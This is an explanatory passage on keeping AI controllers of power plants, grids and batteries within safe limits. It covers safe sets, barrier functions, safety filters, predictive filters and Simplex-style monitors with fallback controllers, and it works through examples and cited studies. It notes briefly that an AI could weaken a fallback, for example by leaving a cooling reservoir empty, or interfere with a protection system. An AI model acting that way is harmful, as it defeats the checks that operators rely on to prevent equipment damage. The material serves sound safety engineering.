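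The backward version finds the states from which the worst disturbances would push the plant over a limit whatever the controller did. The remaining states within the limits form the safe set. One form, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, calculates for each state the smallest distance to the limit that will occur from then on with the best commands and the worst disturbances. For a vessel at 570 °C whose temperature is rising at 2 °C per second, with no disturbances, that distance is 10 °C, which is also the value of 600 − T − 5r². A full reachability calculation therefore yields both the largest safe set and a barrier function for it. When that calculation is too large, engineers can propose a simpler barrier function and check that it works.

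### A neural network that stays inside the set

In *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning in Power Systems*, Tabas and Zhang (2021) built a safe set into a learned controller. Their simulated system has one generator connected to a large grid, a fluctuating load, and a fast power source, such as a battery, that the AI controls. The state consists of the generator's frequency deviation from 60 Hz and its rotor angle relative to the grid. The AI has to keep both close to zero without using much power, so that the generator stays in step with the grid when the load changes.

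The limit region is a rectangle, with one range for the angle and another for the frequency. Tabas and Zhang compute a robust controlled invariant set inside it. The set is a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and corners. They approximate the generator's equations with linear ones and treat the resulting error as part of the disturbance. The set cannot fill the rectangle, because a generator at its largest permitted angle and still running fast is about to exceed that angle.

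An ordinary network could output an unsafe command. In this design, engineers first work out safe commands for each corner of the polytope. Any state inside is a weighted average of the corners, and in a linear system the same weighted average of the corner commands is safe at that state. Halfway between two corners, for example, the average of their safe commands is safe. The network therefore outputs weights instead of a command, and a final layer adjusts them until the weighted average of the corners equals the actual state. Many sets of weights meet this condition, so the network's output still affects which safe command is used. The adjustment took about ten repetitions on average at the start of training and seven by the end.

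Tabas and Zhang trained this network 20 times from scratch, each time on 200 simulated five-second episodes. They also trained a conventional network that lost reward whenever it broke a limit. The conventional network kept breaking limits in training and testing, while the confined one stayed within them.

Their follow-up, *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (2021), moves to a grid with six state variables, nine connection points, three generators, three controllable sources and three loads. It also replaces the corner weights with a direct formula. The network picks a point in a cube, and the formula stretches or shrinks the cube around a known safe command until it exactly fills the set of safe commands. The formula needs only the set's flat sides, which are usually far fewer than its corners, and it lets the network choose any safe command.

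The rotor angles had to stay within 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. The network trained with penalties exceeded this limit at first, then learned to stay within it, but exceeded it again when tested with new disturbances. The confined network stayed within the limit throughout. It also had lower costs than the linear controller that Tabas and Zhang had used to compute the set, so the AI could still improve on a conventional design while confined.

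The experiment gives good evidence that a record of obeying limits in training is a poor substitute for a computed set. It is weaker evidence about real grids, because the simulated grid followed the same linear equations and disturbance limits as the calculation. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes in the grid's layout, such as the loss of a line, which Tabas and Zhang leave to future work.

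### Converters and batteries

More recent work applies barrier functions to the power electronics that connect solar arrays and batteries to the grid. The controllers in these studies are conventional, but the sets would apply equally to a learned controller. A *grid-forming* converter sets the voltage that other devices follow. Its semiconductors tolerate little excess current, so it can shut itself down during a nearby short circuit, when the grid needs support.

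Schneeberger, Mastellone and Dörfler (2025), in *Safety Filter for Limiting the Current of Grid-Forming Matrix Modular Multilevel Converters*, compute a safe set for a converter with a limit of 1.30 times its rated current. They use a computer to search in advance for a barrier function whose condition the converter can always satisfy with its available voltage. When no current is common to all three phases, the edge of the resulting safe set is at about 1.26 times the rated current, which excludes about 3% of the usable current. In simulated short circuits of 300 milliseconds, the current stayed within the limit, but it exceeded the limit under each of three conventional limiting methods. However, the proof covers a slightly idealised converter. It treats the grid voltage as constant over the controller's reaction time, and the program that runs online leaves out the maximum voltage for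 simplicity.

A safe set also has to limit the quantity that does the damage, even if no sensor can measure it. *Improving Fast Charging Safety With Core Temperature Estimation Via Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (Ahamed and Roy, 2026) simulates the fast charging of a small lithium-ion cell with a temperature limit of 323 K (50 °C). An existing barrier method that uses only the surface temperature let the core reach 327.97 K. Adding a barrier function for the core temperature, which a small neural network estimates, kept the core's peak to 323 K but lengthened charging from 713 to 785 seconds, or about 10%. The estimates were accurate to about 0.04 K, but the network was trained on the same thermal model that simulated the cell, so the errors would probably be larger for a real cell.

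The surface temperature in that study raises the same difficulty as the vessel. Current heats the core first and the surface later, so the surface barrier must account for how fast the temperature is changing.

Afshari and Groß's solar converter must stay within several limits at once. Its current may not exceed 1.2 times the rated value for long, and at full sun the voltage of the solar array must stay between 1,060 and 1,310 volts. Below the lower limit, the array produces less power as the voltage falls, which pulls the voltage down further. Afshari and Groß write a separate barrier function for each limit, and their guarantee holds only while some command satisfies all of them. Satisfying them all can be difficult during a grid fault, because the current limit restricts how much power can leave the converter, while the upper voltage limit may require power to leave.

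In one simulation, Afshari and Groß connected an array whose voltage was about 50 degrees out of phase with the rest of the grid. The current briefly exceeded its limit before the system recovered. They accept this because the limit protects against sustained heating, and the semiconductors can survive a short excess. The same result would be a failure for a limit that the equipment must never exceed, such as the pressure at which a vessel bursts.

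### Too many variables

Safe sets are hard to compute for the same reason that a neural network is impossible to test fully, which is that the number of combinations multiplies with each added variable. At 100 values per variable, the six variables of the nine-point grid give a trillion cells. Polytopes have the same problem, because even a box has 64 corners in six dimensions and about a billion in thirty. Schildbach (2025) reports in *Robust MPC for Large-scale Linear Systems* that computing a robust invariant set is almost always impractical with about five or more variables. Random sampling also needs more samples as variables are added, as *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) acknowledges, although graphics processors can do some of the work.

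Tabas and Zhang could handle six variables because they approximated the largest flat-sided set that a linear controller could maintain, instead of computing the true safe set. Such a shortcut usually gives a set smaller than the true one.

The calculation is much easier for systems that engineers call *monotone*. In such a system, a vessel that starts hotter than another, or heats faster, stays hotter under the same commands. For each rate of rise, a computer then only has to find the highest safe temperature, as in the table at the start of this section, instead of testing every temperature. Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems*, use this property to compute sets on three-variable grids with a billion cells in under 50 milliseconds. That is fast enough to recompute a set while a plant runs, for example when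 its limits change with the weather. The method doesn't suit generators that swing against each other, because a generator that is ahead at one moment can be behind at the next.

Schildbach's own solution avoids computing the set. At every step, a computer looks for a sequence of commands that brings the plant to a chosen resting point. It tightens the limits along the way enough to leave room for corrections after any permitted disturbance. If such a plan exists now, one will exist at the next step too, so the states with a plan form an invariant set. The method works for linear systems with many more than five variables, but the computer must find a new plan in time at every step.

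None of these methods comes close to covering a national grid, which has thousands of generators and lines, so engineers have to model one plant or region in detail and treat everything outside it as a disturbance. This makes the result more cautious, as Schildbach notes of simplified models in general.

### Errors in the plant model

A safe set is only as accurate as the model used to calculate it. If deposits in the vessel's cooling system reduce the cooling effect from 0.1 to 0.08, a vessel at 580 °C and rising at 2 °C per second will peak at 605 °C. The calculation does not reveal this problem, because it is correct for a clean cooler.

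Ait Si and colleagues ask how wrong the model can be before a finished controller loses its guarantee. For each cell and command, they measure the distance between the worst predicted next state and the edge of the set the controller relies on. The guarantee holds for any model error smaller than that distance. The distance can be large in the middle of a safe set, but it shrinks to zero at the edge of the largest possible one. The vessel at 580 °C needs all of its cooling, which leaves no margin for model error. Engineers therefore have to include model error in the disturbances from the start and accept a smaller set.

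Learning the boundary of the safe set from data reduces the need for a model but weakens the guarantee that limits will be kept. *Balancing SoC in Battery Cells using Safe Action Perturbations* (2025) trains a network to recognise unsafe battery states and uses it to adjust a reinforcement-learning controller's charging commands. It reports minimal violations, which may be acceptable for limits that prevent slow wear but not for those that prevent fire.

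### When the safe set is small or empty

Allowing for larger disturbances makes the safe set smaller. If the reaction in the vessel can speed up the temperature rise by 0.05 °C per second each second, it cancels half the cooling, and the highest safe temperature when the vessel is warming at 2 °C per second falls from 580 to 560 °C. If the reaction can reach 0.1, it cancels all the cooling, and no state with a rising temperature is safe. If it can exceed the cooling by any amount, the safe set is empty, because a reaction that stayed at full strength would eventually overheat the vessel from any starting point.

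Trodden and colleagues derive formulas for the size of disturbance that is certain to leave no safe states in a linear system. For example, if a system has one variable and any uncorrected deviation grows by 25% per step, their formula shows that a disturbance larger than 80% of the strongest correction leaves no safe states, however wide the limits are. Wider limits can help in a system that settles down by itself, because the plant can drift further while the disturbance lasts.

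The size of the set therefore depends heavily on how engineers choose the worst disturbance. Tabas and Zhang based theirs on the full capacity of the loads and generators they couldn't control. This is simple and cautious, but it allows for every load in the grid jumping from one extreme to the other within a twentieth of a second. That assumption makes sense against an attacker who injects false commands, one of the cases Trodden and colleagues consider. For ordinary changes in demand, a limit on how fast the loads can change would often be more realistic and leave a larger set. But if the loads change faster than that limit, they can push the plant out of the set.

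If the set is empty, it helps to learn this before construction. For the vessel, an empty set would show that no controller, learned or conventional, can make the design safe, and that the owner needs a stronger cooler or a smaller charge of reacting material.

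## Blocking or correcting an unsafe command

A safe set protects equipment only if something checks each command against the set while the plant runs. A *safety filter* does this. It sits between the AI and the actuators, lets safe commands through, and handles unsafe ones in one of three ways, which *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls masking, replacement and projection. *Masking* removes unsafe commands from the AI's options before it chooses. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe choice for a command already known to be safe. *Projection* changes an unsafe choice to the nearest permitted command.

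Suppose two generators feed a line that has room for another 10 MW, and the AI commands increases of 8 and 5 MW. A replacement filter might keep both generators where they are, which is safe but leaves the 10 MW unused. A projection filter would command increases of 6.5 and 3.5 MW. For masking, suppose the AI must choose a whole-number increase from 0 to 10 MW for each generator. Of the 121 possible pairs, the mask removes the 55 that total more than 10 MW, and the AI then picks one of the other 66.

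### Masking and replacement

A network that picks from a list usually gives each option a probability. Masking sets the probability of every unsafe option to zero and scales up the rest. If three options have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20% and the first is unsafe, the other two rise to 60 and 40%. The filter has to identify the safe options at every step, so masking suits short lists.

*Reference-Free Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Grid-Friendly Tie-Line Power Shaping* (2026) applies masking to a steelworks with its own small grid. The mask excludes production steps that would need an occupied furnace, break the order of the process or interrupt a batch that must not stop. Power commands can take continuous values, so the design uses projection to move each one into the range that the equipment can deliver.

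Masking can also work on a continuous range of commands by rescaling it. If a battery can charge or discharge at up to 100 kW but only 40 kW is currently safe, the filter multiplies every command by 0.4, so 50 kW becomes 20 kW. Krasowski and colleagues' version needs a box of safe commands with the same centre as the full range. Tabas and Zhang's network, which can output only safe commands, also works for more complicated shapes.

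A replacement filter needs only one safe command at each step, which it can draw at random from the set of safe commands or take from a trusted backup controller. Krasowski and colleagues note that only the backup controller works when there is no time to compute the full set. They compared the three methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms. All three kept the system safe, and replacement had the best average performance even though it is the simplest. That ranking may not hold for a power plant, where the safe substitute could be a costly reduction in output.

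### Moving to the nearest permitted command

Projection looks for the permitted command a′ that is closest to the AI's command a:

minimise ‖a′ − a‖² over all permitted commands a′

For a single limit of the form g·a ≤ b, where g lists how strongly each part of the command affects the limited quantity, the answer is:

a′ = a − g × (g·a − b) ÷ (g·g)

Each extra megawatt from either generator adds one megawatt to the line, so g is (1, 1) and b is 10. The excess is 3 MW and g·g is 2, so the formula reduces each generator's output by 1.5 MW. Taking all 3 MW from one generator would also satisfy the limit, but it would move the command a distance of 3 rather than 2.1. If only half of the second generator's power flowed over the line, g would be (1, 0.5), and the nearest permitted pair would be 7.6 and 4.8 MW.

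The nearest permitted command may not be the cheapest. If cutting the first generator costs more, engineers can double the weight of its squared change when measuring distance, and the corrected command becomes 7 and 3 MW. The 3 MW removed by the correction must come from somewhere else, so the definition of a permitted command must require generation to match demand.

The formula can fail when two limits apply at once. Suppose the AI commands 12 and 1 MW while the second generator is at its minimum output of 0 MW. The formula gives 10.5 and −0.5 MW, which the second generator can't deliver. The nearest permitted pair is 10 and 0 MW. To find it, a computer has to solve a *quadratic programme*, a standard optimisation problem that here minimises a squared distance within linear limits.

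Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, used the short formula in an early "safety layer" for reinforcement learning. One of their motivations was data-centre cooling, where temperatures and pressures must stay within limits even while the AI is learning. They had no written model of the plant, so they trained a small network on the results of random commands to predict how much each part of a command will change a temperature or other limited quantity in the next step. These predictions supply g, and the correction then takes three lines of code, as long as no more than one limit matters at a time.

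Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on a simulated ball and a simulated spaceship, not on a cooling system. The layer prevented every violation in ten training runs on each of four tasks. When they trained with penalties for approaching the boundary instead, many episodes ended in a violation, however wide the penalty zone was. Newer training methods that also use no filter do better than these penalties. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) reports no violations in an emergency-braking task and low but nonzero violation rates on four other control problems.

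The safety layer checks only one step ahead, so Dalal and colleagues allowed for inertia by starting to correct the ball at 0.1 and 0.9, inside the real boundaries of 0 and 1. This fixed margin was enough for their tasks, but as the heated vessel example shows, it can fail on faster equipment because the margin needed to stop grows with the square of the speed. For data centres, *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) keeps the projection step and adds a digital twin, a simulation of the facility that tests candidate controllers before they run the real one.

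### Filters that plan an escape

Looking further ahead can catch unsafe commands that a one-step check would approve. Each of the two power lines described earlier can carry 100 MW continuously and 120 MW for 15 minutes. If the AI raises their total load to 118 MW and one line then fails, the other carries 118 MW, so a one-step check approves the command. But if the generators can reduce their output by only 1 MW a minute, the remaining line still carries 103 MW after 15 minutes and overheats. The highest safe total is 115 MW, which the operators can reduce to 100 MW in those 15 minutes.

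A *predictive safety filter* makes this kind of test for every command. In the version by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, a computer looks for a sequence of N commands u₀, u₁ and so on that solves this problem:

minimise ‖u₀ − a‖, where
- every command is permitted and every predicted state is within the limits
- the last predicted state is in the terminal set

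The *terminal set* contains states from which a simple, known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. For the power lines, it would be all loads up to 100 MW on the remaining line. The filter passes the AI's command unchanged if that command can be the first step of a plan that safely reaches this set. Otherwise, it issues the closest command that can.

The filter also stores the plan. If it finds no new plan at the next step, it follows the rest of the old one, and the simple controller takes over when the plant reaches the terminal set. A safe command is therefore always available as long as the model is accurate. When the model is uncertain, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits along the plan, and the guarantee holds with a probability the designer chooses.

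Like Schildbach's method, this one avoids computing the full safe set in advance but needs more computing while the plant runs. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that the terminal set can be small, because planning extends safety to every state from which the plant can reach that set within N steps. For a plant with linear equations and limits, the computer finds each plan by solving a quadratic programme. For a nonlinear plant the problem is harder, and the computer may fail to solve it.

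*Model predictive shielding* is a simpler variant that simulates one fixed backup controller, rather than searching for a plan, and checks that the plant stays safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) explains why this can block safe commands. The filter tests switching to the backup after one step, but the backup might only work after several more steps of normal operation. For instance, a steam turbine vibrates heavily in certain speed ranges and must pass through them quickly during start-up. If the backup holds the speed steady, the filter won't let the turbine enter such a range, even though it could safely pass through.

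Using several backup controllers can reduce this problem. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates a library of them in parallel and uses one that leaves the AI a wide choice of commands. The calculation takes milliseconds on average, and the method has run on a real mobile robot and drone. Building a library that covers enough situations is still an open problem.

### A one-step filter on a power grid

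Malik tested the one-step grid filter in the normal conditions described earlier, during line outages, and on a larger grid. The tests use Grid2Op, a simulator that computes the load on every line and ends a run early if the grid collapses. According to the paper's appendix, the AI can either do nothing or disconnect one line. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) notes that many AI grid controllers already simulate commands before issuing them, so the filter's design is fairly typical.

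Malik compares a single learned controller with a two-level one, in which the upper level chooses a goal for the grid's layout and the lower level carries it out. Each runs with and without the filter, giving four variants, though not every test includes all four. Malik trained the controllers only on a small grid with 14 connection points, then tried them on a larger one without retraining.

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived (of 200) | Average peak line load (% of limit) | Commands blocked per run |
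|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions, 30 runs | Single, no filter | 164.3 | 92 | not given |
| | Single, with filter | 187.6 | 89 | not given |
| | Random commands, with filter | 102.1 | 96 | not given |
| Line outages, 20 runs | Single, no filter | 50.35 | 121 | 0 |
| | Single, with filter | 158.0 | 114 | 23.6 |
| | Two-level, with filter | 200.0 | 85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | Single, no filter | 200.0 | 88 | 0 |
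| | Filter only | 200.0 | 91 | 18.8 |
| | Two-level, no filter | 200.0 | 98 | 0 |
| | Two-level, with filter | 200.0 | 87 | 12.4 |

The filter clearly helped the single controller during outages, but the evidence for normal conditions is weaker. Malik doesn't report how much the runs varied, but the averages set an upper limit on the variation because every run lasts between 0 and 200 steps. At that limit, the standard error of the difference between the two learned controllers in normal conditions is about 16 steps, so the observed difference of 23 steps could easily be chance. The difference of 108 steps during outages is about four standard errors, even if the runs varied as much as possible.

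The test on the larger grid does not show whether the filter improves survival, because all four variants survived every run. Malik also reports that the two-level controller averaged 190.2 steps over 20 runs on another unfamiliar grid. This suggests that the controller can transfer to new grids, but the filter blocked only 0.1 commands per run there. The filter also blocked very few of this controller's commands during outages. The controller is probably responsible for most of the performance, but the outage test cannot confirm this because it did not include the two-level controller without a filter.

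Malik calls the limits "hard invariants", meaning they always hold. Yet in normal conditions the 30 filtered runs fell a total of 372 steps short of the maximum. No run can lose more than 200 steps, so at least two ended early. By the same arithmetic, at least five of the 20 filtered runs with the single controller ended early during outages. Peak load in those 20 runs averaged 14% above the limit.

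The filter guarantees only that it never passes a command from the AI that its own simulation predicts will overload a line in the next step. It can't guarantee that the grid stays free of overloads, because an outage can overload a line before the AI does anything, and then there may be no acceptable command left. According to the appendix, the filter replaces a blocked command with doing nothing, apparently without checking whether doing nothing is safe. If an overload persists, the line may disconnect, as *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) explains, and its load shifts to the other lines. Malik acknowledges the one-step limitation and suggests simulating further ahead to catch delayed overloads.

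The description of the filter is also inconsistent. The main text sets the threshold at 100% of a line's limit and replaces a blocked command with the acceptable command that changes least, while the appendix sets the threshold at 98% and replaces a blocked command with no action. These may be writing errors, since the paper still contains a drafting note about missing figures, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which version was used.

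*Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) describes a similar filter more cautiously, as a practical filter rather than a formal safety certificate. The filter simulates an electric vehicle's steering a short way ahead and picks the acceptable command nearest to the AI's. When the vehicle started up to 4.2 metres off its path, the filter intervened often but did not prevent every departure from the permitted corridor.

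### Controllers that come to depend on the filter

If the filter is active during training, the AI can learn to rely on it. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this with a simulated drone flying a figure-of-eight. They trained some controllers without a filter and others behind a predictive filter, with a penalty proportional to the size of each correction. They then tested every controller with and without the filter, with a maximum score of 250.

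| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |

With a small penalty, the controller relies on the filter to fly safely and is nearly useless without it. A larger penalty removes this dependence but slightly reduces performance. Without the filter, however, every controller broke limits, including the one whose score did not change. If a plant's filter fails, a fallback controller should therefore take over from the AI, however well the AI has performed.

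Adding a filter only after training can reduce a controller's performance. The controller trained without one scored 222.1 alone but 200.2 with the filter, because it repeatedly issued commands that would cross limits and the filter repeatedly corrected them. Engineers call this rapid back-and-forth *chattering*, and in a power plant it would wear out valves and switches. Training with the filter and a penalty weight of 10 cut the commands' rate of change by about three quarters. Filtered training also broke limits in 0.22% of steps, compared with 82.8% for unfiltered training without penalties, although each step took about five times as long to compute.

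On a real drone, the best filtered training raised the score from 263.5 to 316.1 out of 375. However, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set aside outliers, so the filter's allowance for model error was less than half the largest error measured. That is acceptable for a drone in a laboratory, but the outliers could be the most important cases for a reactor.

### Filtering in the environment or in the policy

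Projection can also make learning harder because it turns many commands into the same one. On the line with 10 MW of room, commands of 7 and 4, 8 and 5, or 9 and 6 MW all become 6.5 and 3.5 MW. All three earn the same reward, so the AI can't learn from the reward that 9 and 6 was further from safe than 7 and 4. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*.

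The effect depends on where designers place the filter during training. They can treat it as part of the environment, so that the AI learns from the results of its commands after filtering. Or they can make it the final layer of the AI's *policy* (its rule for choosing commands), so that the training calculation passes through the projection. The second option gives the AI more direct information about the filter, but that information disappears where aliasing occurs. In the example, a small increase in both commands leaves the filtered output unchanged, so the calculation shows no benefit from changing them.

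Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, both designs have the same best achievable performance. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was inside the policy. Penalizing large corrections helps with both designs, and with suitable remedies, the filter inside the policy matched or outperformed the environment design on a range of tasks. For an energy company, the environment design is probably simpler to start with, since it works with any learning algorithm without modifying it.

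Masking avoids the problem because the AI never proposes an unsafe command. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Enhancing Resilience of Microgrids under Extreme Weather Events* (2026) uses masking for this reason, limiting the charging commands according to how full the battery is instead of cutting off values that are too high or too low. Krasowski and colleagues add that projection makes the AI try commands on the edge of the safe set disproportionately often. When the model of the equipment is uncertain, a small error does the most harm at that edge.

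### When a filter costs no performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not reduce what an AI can achieve, contrary to what engineers often assume. The theorem applies to a perfect filter, which uses the largest possible safe set and changes a command only if the command would take the system out of that set.

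A perfect filter passes every safe command unchanged, so the best safe controller would perform just as well behind it. Anything an AI does behind the filter is also safe, so it can't outperform that controller. The best result with the filter therefore equals the best safe result, and an algorithm that reliably finds the best controller in ordinary training will also find the best safe controller when trained behind the filter.

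The theorem compares the AI only with other safe controllers, so a controller that breaks limits could still earn more. It also requires that the same filter be present in training and in use, that every run start in the safe set, and that the system's behaviour not change over time. Real plants rarely meet all these conditions, partly because equipment ages. Engineers usually settle for a smaller safe set that they can compute, and the commands it wrongly excludes may be the profitable ones. The performance lost to filtering therefore comes from an imperfect filter or from adding it after training, and better models and training can reduce the loss.

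Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car on two tasks, with five training runs per task. The first filter simulated the car's path under a backup controller and allowed no violations. The second used a neural network's estimate of the safe set and allowed some violations, though fewer than training without a filter. With either filter, the car performed at least as well as it did with unfiltered controllers. The first filter's terminal set was easy to choose because a stopped car is safe. Energy equipment often lacks such an easy choice, since a reactor still produces heat after shutdown and a grid can't stop without a blackout.

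### When no command passes

Sometimes every command available to a filter is unsafe. The disturbance may be larger than the designers allowed for, two limits may conflict, or the plant may have been outside the safe set when the AI took over. If an outage turns 10 MW of room on the example line into a 2 MW overload while both generators are at minimum output, no command to them will help. Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* that the worst attacks on a grid can also leave no safe command.

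When no command satisfies every limit, the filter must still issue one. One solution is to allow small violations of the limits but penalise them heavily. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) add a second optimisation that minimises violations instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution. They prove that it steers the system back towards the states where the ordinary filter works. This suits a power line that can exceed its temperature limit for a few minutes, but not a pressure vessel that would burst if it exceeded its limit.

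Another solution is a fixed emergency action. *STEMS* (2025), a control system for buildings, stops charging the battery and reduces heating and cooling power if it finds no safe command. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) has the robot stop, back up to the last state that had a safe command, search again more widely, and finally call a human operator. It recommends publishing how often the robot uses these steps, because a robot that stands still can have a perfect safety record. An AI-controlled turbine can likewise have a perfect safety record if its filter keeps cutting its output.

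### When time runs out

A filter must also finish before the next command is due, which is within 180 seconds at Darmstadt and 20 milliseconds for the simulated drone. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that the guarantees of predictive filters depend on the calculation finishing in time and do not cover every failure of the software performing it. It also describes giving each command an expiry time, because a late command may no longer suit the plant's current state.

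*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) counts how often a safety filter finds no permitted command in a simulated cruise control that keeps a car's distance from the one ahead. In 90,000 steps, one version of the filter resorted to its emergency action 1,224 times. No permitted command existed in 812 of those cases, and in the other 412 the software failed to find one that did. Failures affected only 1.4% of steps but 140 of the 180 runs, so the operators of a plant that runs for months would have to expect them.

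A backup must therefore be ready before the calculation begins. For automated vehicles, *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) suggests using a safe intermediate result, the rest of the previous plan, or a stopping plan that a separate computer can prepare in parallel. The cruise control allows a simpler method, because braking harder never makes any of its limits harder to meet. The filter can test full braking first. If full braking passes, the filter has a safe command before it searches for a better one, and if it fails, no permitted command exists. Full cooling could serve as the backup in a plant, but only if cooling too fast does not break another limit, such as the one on thermal stress in a reactor vessel.

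## Monitors and fallback controllers

*Run-time assurance* can take control away from the AI altogether, whereas a safety filter only changes individual commands. A monitor checks the plant's state while the AI runs it and, if necessary, a fallback controller takes over early enough to keep the plant within its limits. The monitor does not have to find a better command, so it can be much simpler than a filter that solves an optimisation problem at every step.

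The difficult part is timing the handover. The heated vessel described earlier has a limit of 600 °C and a five-second delay before full cooling starts. When it is warming by 2 °C per second, the last safe temperature is 570 °C. A monitor that checks once a second must hand over at 568 °C, because the vessel can warm by another 2 °C before the next check.

This assumes that the AI does nothing to speed up the rise. Suppose the AI can also switch on a heater that adds 0.1 °C per second to the rate each second, and the heater stays on until the cooling starts. In the worst case it runs for six seconds, one before the next check and five before the cooling begins. The vessel warms by 13.8 °C in that time and its rate reaches 2.6 °C per second, so it climbs another 33.8 °C under full cooling. The monitor must then hand over at:

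600 − 13.8 − 33.8 = 552.4 °C

A threshold of 552.4 °C is safe whatever the AI commands, but 568 °C is safe only if the AI never uses the heater at the wrong moment. Engineers can raise the first threshold to 565.4 °C by making the handover cut power to the heater immediately.

### Simplex, safety bags and an aviation standard

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published the best-known version of this design in 2001 and called it Simplex. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two controllers so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Slides on Sha's paper, *Using simplicity to control complexity*, give the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight control software has a new, sophisticated primary controller and a secondary one based on the older 747.

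In Simplex, the monitor checks only that the complex controller's command will leave the plant in a state from which the simple controller can recover. Nobody has to judge whether the command is correct. The recoverable states are usually a smaller set than the full safe set, because the simple controller may not use the best possible commands. For example, if the vessel's fallback can apply only half cooling, the last safe temperature when the vessel is heating at 2 °C per second drops from 570 to 550 °C.

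Engineers also call this arrangement a *safety bag*. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, define it as an architecture that can prevent an AI failure from putting the system in a hazardous state. Winther proposed a similar design for AI in 2006.

The standards body ASTM International has a standard, F3269, for using monitors and fallback controllers in aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, cite the 2017 version, for unmanned aircraft, as an industry endorsement of guarding AI with conventionally engineered components. The 2021 version covers aircraft systems that contain "complex functions", which can include AI. Manufacturers must normally show before a flight that such a function meets its safety requirements, but the standard allows checks during the flight to meet those requirements instead. The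 structure is not specific to aircraft, but turbines and grids need their own evidence that the monitor acts in time.

### Plants with a separate protection system

Winther and Fredriksen, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, apply the idea to existing plants that already have a conventional controller. In their first example, the plant also has an independent protection system, as nuclear plants do. Engineers add the AI and a monitor. In each control cycle, the monitor selects either the AI or the existing controller to run the next one. The monitor checks the plant's state instead of the AI's commands, so it intervenes as late as possible and gives the AI the most freedom.

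If the AI drives the plant towards a limit and the monitor misses it, the protection system shuts the plant down. The owner loses production, but the equipment survives. Winther and Fredriksen therefore treat the AI in this design as mainly a threat to reliability, and the old controller's job is to prevent needless shutdowns. The safety argument needs only additional evidence that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with the protection system. The argument would fail if the AI could change a setting in the protection system or overload a network that the system depends on.

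Their reasoning is sound as long as shutdowns stay rare. Any protection system occasionally fails to act, so an AI that calls on it ten times as often makes an accident more likely. Some damage, such as the pump wear described earlier, happens even when no limit is reached.

### Plants without one

In their other example, the plant has no separate protection system, and its ordinary control program also keeps it safe. Once the AI takes over the ordinary control, the monitor and the old program have to provide all the safety. Winther and Fredriksen list three claims that the engineers must then support:

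- The monitor detects that the plant has left its defined bounds, and transfers control before the plant becomes unsafe.
- The old controller can avoid an unsafe state from that point.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

The claim about the monitor needs evidence such as the vessel's threshold of 552.4 °C. Winther and Fredriksen suggest barrier functions as one way to support the claims about the monitor and the old controller.

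A good service record does not establish that an old controller can safely take over from an AI. A boiler controller may have worked well for twenty years, but only in states that its own control actions produced. The AI may run the plant hotter or closer to full load, so the old controller could take over in a state it has never handled, when something is already going wrong. Engineers therefore have to test the old controller from the states in which a handover can happen.

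Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that Simplex handles software failures well, but a physical failure can change how the plant responds, and a fallback controller designed for a healthy plant may no longer work. Their version adds a more robust fallback controller and a monitor that estimates the uncertainty in the plant's response.

Winther and Fredriksen consider the claim about interference to be routine in safety engineering, though not trivial. Running the old controller on its own computer is an obvious precaution, but the AI can also disable a fallback without touching its software. If full cooling needs a reservoir of cold water, an AI that saves money by leaving the reservoir nearly empty has disabled the fallback. The monitor must therefore measure the water level as well as the temperature.

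They prefer the design with separate protection but consider the other design viable in many situations, depending on how fast the plant can change. The Darmstadt hot-water tank changes over minutes, so there is plenty of time for a handover. The plasma in the EXL-50U tokamak needs correction within milliseconds, so a monitor that checked once a second would be too slow.

### AI that keeps learning

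A controller that learns while it runs the plant could adapt as parts wear and demand changes. Winther and Fredriksen argue that run-time assurance permits such learning. The monitor treats the AI as a black box, so the safety claim still holds as the AI keeps learning, just as it does after retraining.

The consultancy Adelard is much more doubtful. To justify using a continuously learning AI, an owner would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Adelard would limit such AI to applications that can tolerate any future behaviour. It is also concerned about ordinary updates, because retraining can introduce errors with no apparent connection to what the engineers changed.

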